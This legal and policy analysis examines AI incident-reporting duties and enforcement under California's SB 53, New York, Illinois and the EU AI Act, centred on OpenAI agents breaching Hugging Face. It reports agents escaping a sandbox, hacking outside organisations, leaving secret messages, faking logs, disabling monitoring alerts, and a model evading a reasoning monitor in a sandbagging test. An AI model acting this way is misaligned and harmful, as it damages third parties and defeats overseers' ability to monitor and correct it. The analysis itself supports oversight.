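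OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company discovered the incident on 20 July. OpenAI announced the next day that its models had compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

The table counts each deadline from 20 July, on the assumption that New York's and Illinois's 72 hours also start at discovery.

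| Rule | Deadline | In force in July 2026? | Do the facts meet the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 4 August | Yes | State officials said no; arguable on facts published later |
| California, 24 hours | 21 July | Yes | No known danger to life |
| New York, 72 hours | 23 July | No | Same doubt as in California |
| Illinois, 72 hours | 23 July | No | Same doubt as in California |
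| EU Code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 25 July | Yes, but the Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August | Probably, if the Act covers the models involved |

If the deadlines had run from the end of the attack on 13 July, the EU report would have been due on 18 July, two days before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

### Whether California's definition covered the breach

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so deception was the only possible ground for reporting it.

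The exclusion in California's law applies only to deception that the developer designed the evaluation to bring out. When OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox, they were in a test designed to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably fell outside the exclusion for this reason. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

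They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI. In July, they noted that the agents might simply have used every available means of solving the task, and that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR published its investigation on 26 August. According to Mission Local's account, the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Faking a log that the developer could use to check on a model is a fairly clear example of a deceptive technique that subverts monitoring.

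The risk condition is harder to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes a catastrophe somewhat more likely, and that an attack with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm the law describes. Their objection is fair, but the deception clause can't require large-scale harm, because SB 53 covers that separately and the clause would then add nothing. SB 53 also lists an autonomous cyberattack as one way a catastrophic risk can arise, and the agents carried one out against a real company after escaping their developer's control.

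The facts known by the end of August gave reasonable grounds for treating the breach as a critical safety incident. Snow's testimony does not settle the question, because he gave it 16 days before METR's report appeared. If the fake logs made the breach reportable, the 15 days arguably began when OpenAI discovered them, which was no later than 26 August. The deadline would then have been no later than 10 September.

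OpenAI may have had earlier warnings. Mission Local writes that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but limited the outside investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report therefore cannot establish when OpenAI knew enough for a deadline to start.

There is no public sign that OpenAI filed an incident report with California. Snow's testimony suggests it did not, although such reports are confidential. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that could mean an informal call.

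On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the breach under other laws, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

### What OpenAI told the EU

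According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about their incidents before the incidents became public. The Commission therefore knew about OpenAI's incident by 21 July, well within five days of the company discovering it. But a briefing may not count as the initial report that the Code requires. The officials still expected more information from both companies and had not decided whether to follow up more formally.

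In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report but would not give its date, so it is unclear whether the company met the 25 July deadline. There was also some confusion about which incident the report described. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) quoted Regnier while covering a different case, in which OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a noticeboard. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, published on 18 September, OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the use of the wiki. Euractiv's account is probably more reliable because it is later and distinguishes between the incidents.

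Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report even the Hugging Face breach. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach was probably exempt because the AI Act excludes testing done before a model goes on the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, replies that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe, so its provider had to report serious incidents.

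The alliance has the better argument about this breach. The Code's test is whether the provider's model was involved "directly or indirectly", and Sol was. But OpenAI later said the agents had mainly used the unreleased research model. If they had used only that model, the exclusion would have been much harder to dismiss. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also considers this incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

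The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a contained test. An agent that reaches another company's servers is acting in the real world, but the Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" to mean planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned a contained test.

The Act and the Code also differ on what counts as a serious incident. Article 3(49) of the Act, as enacted in 2024, defines one by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code lists cybersecurity breaches, which the Act does not, but under the Code the Act's definitions take precedence. A provider could therefore argue that a break-in with little lasting damage is not legally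 a serious incident. OpenAI seems not to have taken this position on the Hugging Face incident, since it filed a report.

The EU may soon give an official answer to the dispute. It is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks by their agents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

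### Incidents OpenAI did not report

The German wiki, DseWiki, is for software developers. Four security researchers found 14,666 edits on 4,584 of its pages between 11 May and 2 July that they attributed to 3,103 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems. The agents stored results there and left hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site.

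A second group of researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a registry of software packages, in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious claims. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case but had received no formal report.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads the duty to report "serious incidents" rather narrowly. That inference seems right, but neither case is a clear violation. Leaving notes on a wiki that anyone can edit is a nuisance to its owners, and failed attempts to exploit a site are closer to what the Code calls a near miss, which does not need its own report. The duty to report those attempts depends on whether any succeeded. In the RubyGems case, OpenAI and the researchers disagree about what the agents were trying to do.

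In mid-September OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster. The framework can define a reportable incident more broadly than the law does, but like OpenAI's other policies, it leaves the company to judge which cases qualify.

### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organizations during cybersecurity evaluations. A misconfiguration had left test environments connected to the internet when they should have been isolated, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the evaluations back to April.

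The argument for a report in California is weaker than it was for OpenAI. No one is known to have been injured. The models had internet access because of Anthropic's mistake, so they did not need to deceive the company to get it. The deception clause does not apply unless they hid what they were doing.

Under the Code, a serious enough break-in at a real organization would fall in the five-day category. Anthropic must have known about the breaches by 30 July, so its initial report would have been due by 4 August at the latest. The Commission had a briefing before the announcement, but it is not publicly known whether Anthropic followed it with a formal report. One of the three models was internal, so the testing exclusion is a stronger defence for that breach than for the other two.

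### The Medicare portal

In September 2026, the Australian government learned that the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, had been accessed in June. California's complaint against OpenAI includes incidents involving Australian government websites among its allegations, IBTimes UK reports.

A delay of about three months may not breach a 15-day or 72-hour rule, because the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. If the access took place on 30 June and the developer discovered it that day, the deadlines would have been 3 July under a 72-hour rule, 5 July under the Code's rule for serious cybersecurity breaches, and 15 July in California. If the developer found out only in September, it would not have missed any of the deadlines.

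California's definition probably does not cover the case, since access to a website is not an injury. In the EU, reporting again depends on whether the breach was serious. The Code's two-day deadline for critical infrastructure applies only to serious and irreversible disruption, so access alone would not trigger it. Any required report would go to an office in California or to the AI Office in Brussels, not to the Australian government. A developer can therefore meet its reporting deadline without telling the owner of the affected system.

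### Proposals for wider definitions

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such escapes, and that governments are demanding change. In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, Fortune (2026) reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the July breach had not triggered the law, and that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes.

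State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. The claim is hard to test because SB 1047 never took effect, and Wiener, who was running for Congress at the time, had an interest in making it.

Arnold and Llerena offer the most detailed proposal. They would require developers to report the theft of a model or the loss of control over it, even if nobody is hurt. More generally, they want the duty to report to depend on whether an event would change what the government or the public understands about the risks, such as by revealing an unexpected ability or a security failure. They object that the present definition requires a developer to establish that a model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has increased before reporting, although reports are meant to help others find that out.

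They also want reports to state how strong the barriers were that the model broke through, what instructions it had received, how long the developer took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. In the Hugging Face case, these details would help show whether the model defeated good security or faced little or none.

California's Legislature would have to make these changes, because SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no general power to redefine a critical safety incident. The Department of Technology's yearly review does not cover that definition either. In the EU, lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether the Act should cover more of the testing phase, according to MLex.

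### The risk of too many reports

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". If developers had to report every unexpected action by a model, a small state office could spend its time on harmless failures and overlook a dangerous one. Developers might also report everything to protect themselves, taking staff away from containing an incident to write about it.

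The lawsuit against OpenAI gives a rough idea of how many reports a broad definition would produce. California alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. The court has not tested these figures, and they do not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. If five developers each had a similar record, they would file about 400 reports under a broad definition. An office could read 400 of California's short forms but could not investigate each one in depth.

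Arnold and Llerena would therefore sort incidents by severity. Developers would have to report a small number immediately and could cover most of the others in periodic reports. If a full report would interfere with containing an incident, a brief notice would be enough at first. On a smaller scale, the Code already lets a provider combine several similar serious incidents in one report if they happen within the same reporting period.

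Separate tiers address most of the concern about the number of reports, because the state can ask for little information about minor incidents and require detailed reports only for the worst. But a developer must still decide which tier an incident belongs in, often within days and before it understands what happened. A rule that puts any intrusion into an outsider's systems in the higher tier would at least be easy to apply. It would have covered the Hugging Face incident and all three of Anthropic's breaches without anyone having to decide whether a model had been deceptive.

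A narrow definition also has a drawback, because it can exclude prominent incidents. If the Office of Emergency Services keeps to the view it took in August, its first yearly summary of critical safety incidents, expected in 2027, will leave out the Hugging Face breach, the best-known AI incident of 2026.

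## How compliance is checked and enforced

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer writes its own safety rules, and California can fine it for breaking them. No fine under the law had become public by early December 2026, and the state's lawsuit against OpenAI relies mainly on older laws. The European Commission has much stronger powers, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, but has been able to use them only since 2 August 2026.

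### How a company's own policy becomes binding

Before 2026, a developer that broke a promise in its safety framework risked little more than criticism. California changed this by requiring large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and making failure to do so grounds for a penalty. The other grounds are failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a prohibited false statement, and failing to report an incident.

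Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have outside experts test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. SB 53 does not require that test, but once the promise is in the framework, skipping the test for one model is a violation, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The developer can remove the promise, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the justification and the law sets no standard for it, so it might be enough to say that competitors don't run the test, if that were true.

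The 30 days run from the change, so the public may learn of it only after a model has been released under it. A developer could drop the outside test from its framework on 1 June, release an untested model on 2 June and publish the new framework on 1 July. It would argue that it had complied with the framework in force on the day of release. The Attorney General could answer that a developer must follow its published framework, which on 2 June was still the old one. That reading fits the purpose of the law better, because otherwise nobody outside the company could know which framework applied. But the 30-day period seems to imply that a change can take effect before the company publishes it.

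SB 53 also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so good faith alone does not protect a company that badly misreads its own policy.

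There is no such exception for breaking the framework itself. A developer that honestly misunderstands a commitment may not be liable for saying it complied, but it has still violated the framework. Its good faith could at most reduce the penalty, which depends on the violation's severity.

SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. The Attorney General may still be able to act against a smaller developer under California's Unfair Competition Law, though this is untested. That law covers any unlawful business practice, and SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws.

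### Why vague promises are safer

Two developers might each test a new model for three days before releasing it. If the first promised at least ten days of testing in its framework and the second promised "appropriate" testing, only the first has clearly broken its commitment. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to replace numbers and deadlines with phrases such as "where appropriate".

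Anthropic's current policy separates firm commitments from recommendations for the whole industry. This split is consistent with this incentive, although Anthropic gives a different reason for it.

The laws place some limits on how vague a framework can be. A California framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, and the Attorney General could argue that a few empty sentences are not a "compliant document". New York's stricter wording leaves less room for vagueness. But neither law sets a minimum level of safety, so a developer could comply by describing a weak testing programme in great detail.

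### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public test of the duty came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project made its accusation publicly rather than in court.

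The dispute is about which safeguards a High cybersecurity rating requires. The framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses a model with that rating on a large scale internally. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". But Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that on page 29 the company acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

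OpenAI replied that the misalignment safeguards apply only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the model had not shown that ability in its tests, and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify it.

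Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. His reading fits the text better, because the framework ties the safeguards to the High rating and does not mention autonomy as a second condition. OpenAI's factual claim is also hard to assess, because the company conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

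The system card advertises the model's ability to "take on long-running tasks". That is not quite the same as long-range autonomy, since users can also steer the model while it works, according to the card. But a company that sells a model for long tasks should expect questions when it says the model cannot work independently for long.

If the clarification changed what the framework required, it was a material modification, and OpenAI had to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Counting from the release on 5 February, the deadline was 7 March. OpenAI published no new version of the Preparedness Framework. It can avoid this second problem only by maintaining that the framework always had the narrower meaning.

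OpenAI could also point out that its rating was precautionary. This defence is weak because OpenAI had announced that it was "activating" the safeguards, but it shows a risk in SB 53. If a cautious rating creates legal duties that a less cautious one would not, a developer has a reason to wait for proof before rating its model higher.

A court would need facts that are not public. SB 53 applies only if training the model took more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI has not published the figure. The misalignment safeguards concern large-scale internal use, so the Attorney General would also have to show how widely OpenAI's staff used the model and which protections were in place.

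The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state laws, including those on AI transparency, but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The office has not announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex. After the Hugging Face breach in July, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again asking whether OpenAI had put the same safeguards in place. By then, OpenAI's autonomy argument was much harder to make, at least for newer models, because the agents had operated inside another company's systems for more than two days.

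### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project made a second accusation, about the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI had published in May to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI says it will assess each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It will then assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, with different safeguards for each tier.

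Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contain no such tiers. The cards report results under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulation.

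This accusation is simpler than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex and probably stronger. If OpenAI didn't assign the tiers, it didn't follow its own framework. If it assigned them but left them out of its transparency report, the problem is that a large developer's report must summarize the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. OpenAI's best answer is that the Preparedness results are the same assessment under another name. That may work for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it is much less convincing for loss of control.

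The missing tier for harmful manipulation matters less here, because the required summaries cover only catastrophic risks.

SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each of the three releases counted as one violation, or $12 million if each release's four missing tiers counted separately.

### Maximum fines for a company with $20 billion in turnover

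The table gives the highest penalty for a company with annual worldwide turnover of $20 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine | For this company | Share of turnover | Other means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | None for published reports beyond a lawsuit by the Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.005%, then 0.015% | Registration; further reports on request |
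| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.005%, then 0.015% | Disclosure statement; yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | 3% | Information requests, evaluations, restriction or withdrawal of a model |

A company would have to commit 600 violations in California to owe as much as the EU maximum fine, or 201 in New York or Illinois, where the first violation costs $1 million and each later one $3 million.

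California's maximum fine is $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in every 26 minutes. If a new model is expected to bring in a tenth of that revenue, a day's delay costs the company more than $5 million. A company that considered only money would therefore rather pay the fine than delay the launch to finish a required test. The fine matters more to a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, for which it is 0.2% of annual revenue.

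The penalty for failing to register is even lower. In Illinois, a large developer that operates without a current disclosure statement can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, according to National Law Review. Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the act, and private parties cannot sue under it.

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. The state can act against companies that do not, but a spokesperson would not say how, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A new office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust), will administer the law.

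### What the European Commission can do

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to establish whether the provider complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model through an API, or request its source code.

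Article 93 goes further than anything in the state laws. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before that, it may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers commitments of its own.

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its main duties, refuses access or gives misleading information. This helps with the problem that stalled the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because a company risks a fine if it declines to reveal how it used its model.

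A company that departs from its own framework breaks the law in California, but not necessarily in the EU, where the Code of Practice is voluntary. The Commission has to show that a signatory breached the Act itself. It must take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but breaking those commitments is not a separate offence.

The Commission made information requests in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began. It has since been investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks by their agents, but has not announced a fine or restricted a model. By December it had held these powers for only four months, which is too short a time to tell whether it will use the stronger ones.

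### California's case against OpenAI

Within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI on behalf of several states and faulted the company for failing to confirm that its testing environment was actually isolated.

California moved from questions to a formal investigation of OpenAI. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI and its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information. When Bonta sued OpenAI in November, his office said the company had still not answered "detailed questions" about the attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI,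 alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

The lawsuit is the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Besides the public nuisance claim, California alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing. Under the same law, it also alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The state is seeking a court order requiring safer practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The defendants are OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. No court has ruled on the allegations.

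The older laws have three advantages over SB 53 here. First, the state does not have to prove that the breach was a critical safety incident, when its own emergency officials said in August that it was not. Second, the state can ask a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money. Third, the $2,500 penalty for each violation may add up to more than SB 53's $1 million. That would take more than 400 violations, but California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication separately. If a court counted 100,000, the maximum would be $250 million for each defendant.

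The Unfair Competition Law also lacks SB 53's express exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so OpenAI's safety promises are easier to challenge under that consumer law than under SB 53.

One allegation may still be relevant to SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developer. According to Bonta, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The exclusion for evaluations might have helped OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, but it would not help here because ordinary internal use is not an evaluation. The state would still have to prove that the rule's other conditions were met.

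OpenAI says it has worked openly to understand and correct such behaviour, including by publishing independent reports. In its September framework for reporting incidents, it promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. That promise probably isn't enforceable as a separate policy, but it would become enforceable if OpenAI made it part of its frontier AI framework.

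### Whistleblowers

California's law relies heavily on employees to report violations, because outsiders cannot see whether a company follows its framework. A frontier developer may not prevent a covered employee from reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish the employee for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report but does not have to be right.

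*Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) traces support for these protections partly to the backlash OpenAI faced in May 2024 for pressing departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company.

The protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety tester qualifies, but an engineer who notices by chance that a test never took place may not. That engineer would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. Contractors and outside evaluators are in a weaker position because the definition refers only to employees.

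A covered employee can report a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct it. The list excludes journalists and the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives incident reports and the confidential summaries on internal use. An employee who knew that one of those summaries was false would do better to tell the Attorney General than the office.

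Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director the report accuses. This makes it difficult for senior managers to claim later that they did not know about a report.

If a developer fires an employee who made a report, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway. A court can order temporary relief during the case and award legal fees to an employee who wins. Unlike the penalty clause, these protections let employees sue for themselves, and they apply to smaller frontier developers too.

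From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymized yearly report on what covered employees have disclosed. These reports will give the first official indication of whether employees use the disclosure channel.

Illinois protects covered employees in much the same way and also requires large developers to provide anonymous reporting channels. The EU's AI Act applies the Union's general whistleblower directive to reports of violations, and that directive also covers staff who do not work on safety.

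### Auditors and evaluators

The Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, who can look for problems without waiting for an employee to report them. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of a company becoming a large frontier developer if that is later. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest. It assesses the company's internal controls and whether the company has substantially complied with the act. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send them to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General.

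An Illinois auditor could have settled much of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by checking which safeguards were in place before staff used the model. But the audit compares a company's conduct with its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework can pass easily. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, so even with the ban on financial conflicts, the auditor may be reluctant to lose a client.

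OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which requires audits. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, the original version of New York's RAISE Act also required audits, but legislators removed the requirement after industry opposition. The companies' support for the Illinois bill suggests that leading developers no longer consider audits an unacceptable burden. September's White House accord also provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

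An evaluator tests the model or the company's claims about it, whereas an auditor checks whether the company followed its rules. New York has begun to build a public institution, the Center for AI Responsibility and Research at the State University of New York's Binghamton campus, which will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. It has $55 million in donations and capital funding. How useful the center is will depend on whether it can test models before release, because otherwise it will find problems only after the public has been exposed to them.

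Evaluators who work inside a company can see more, as METR did when it investigated Anthropic's research. But METR had that access because Anthropic allowed it. Developers with something to hide are the least likely to allow such access, even though it would be most useful there.

Two California bills concern who would do such checks. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the Attorney General approve private organizations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits for injury or property damage. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and allowed the public to report misconduct by auditors.

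SB 813 would have rewarded outside checks but not required them. Developers could have looked for the most lenient certifier, and an injured person might then have lost a lawsuit because of a poor certificate. AB 1405 dealt with the quality of auditors but did not require frontier developers to hire one. Neither bill would have replaced the audit requirement that legislators removed from SB 53.

In October 2026, CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that Governor Newsom had signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards, but the article did not name them. They may have been the new laws on companion chatbots for children and chatbot-enabled toys, so the article does not show that SB 813 or AB 1405 became law.

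### Disclosure first, verification later

Critics object that SB 53 requires companies to publish claims but gives no one the job of checking them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law's main duty is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and follow it. He was criticizing OpenAI for failing to do even this much, but his summary also describes how little the law demands.

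In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend SB 53 as a first step. AI changes so fast that premature rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to produce the evidence legislators need to write better rules. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

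Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organizations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, the adviser Dean Ball is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen works for California's Office of Emergency Services. The report discloses these moves and says the contributors completed their work before them.

SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services review incident reports and the Attorney General sue, but it gives neither the power to test a model or order an audit. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas, as Bonta did, but those obtain documents and answers, not independent test results. Singer, Bateman and colleagues are therefore too generous to the statute when they write that its "trust but verify" approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim.

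The two accusations against OpenAI offer some support to each side. The Midas Project made them without inside access, by comparing the company's published frameworks with its published system cards. OpenAI then had to explain the differences, which is how disclosure is supposed to work. But ten months after the first accusation, the public still does not know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had the disputed safeguards, or whether OpenAI ever assigned the missing tiers.

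In August, OpenAI proposed that SB 53 should require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose confidential information, The Next Web reported. Developers could not avoid this duty by writing a vaguer framework, because it would apply regardless of what the framework said. But without an auditor or inspector, the state would still rely on the developer to say whether its monitoring worked.

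From 2028, the Illinois audits will allow a useful comparison with California, which dropped its audit requirement in 2025. The largest developers operate in both states and will probably use much the same framework in each. If the audits uncover violations that nobody could have found in the companies' public documents, California will have evidence for restoring the requirement.

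## How one set of rules can stand in for another

A frontier developer can sometimes meet several sets of rules at once, either by writing one document that satisfies two laws or because a regulator accepts compliance with another set of rules in place of its own. Congress could also override state laws and leave developers with only federal duties. By December 2026, OpenAI was using one document in both California and the EU, and most large developers had signed the EU's Code of Practice. Congress had not overridden any state's frontier AI law.

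Shared documents are possible because the rules have similar requirements. CSIS found that all nine policies it compared call for a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. CSIS thinks the policies overlap because the same companies and experts helped write them. For example, Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California Report and vice-chaired the EU Code's working group on transparency.

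### One OpenAI document for California and the EU

Under California's SB 53, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the frontier AI framework that the company must follow. In the EU, the document is only the public summary of OpenAI's safety and security framework. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU.

OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The two documents differ in several ways.

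| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models with a "plausible chance" of reaching High or Critical | Models that SB 53 or the EU's systemic-risk rules cover |
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
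| Cyberattacks and biological weapons | High and Critical levels | Tiers 2 and 3, in much the same words |
| AI self-improvement | A separate category | Part of a wider category, loss of control |
| Manipulation | Removed in April 2025 | Included, but without defined tiers |
| Response to the greatest risks | Halt development at Critical until safeguards meet a Critical standard | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
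| Less careful rivals | OpenAI may lower its requirements | No such provision |

OpenAI also added sections on incident response, security and updates to Model Reports. It promises to assess the framework at least once a year and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

Manipulation is the most visible addition, but OpenAI commits to little on it. It describes its approach as exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. Because the framework defines no tiers for manipulation, at most three tiers can be missing from a system card, although the Midas Project's complaint implies four. OpenAI's promise to use tiers also applies only "where appropriate and practicable", which gives it a better defence than its claim that the Preparedness results are an equivalent assessment.

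That claim is weakest for loss of control. A model reaches Tier 2 if it matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. Astra was below High in self-improvement, but in OpenAI's sandbagging test it usually evaded the monitor that read its reasoning. One test is not enough to place Astra in Tier 2, but it shows that a model below High in self-improvement can still raise serious questions about loss of control.

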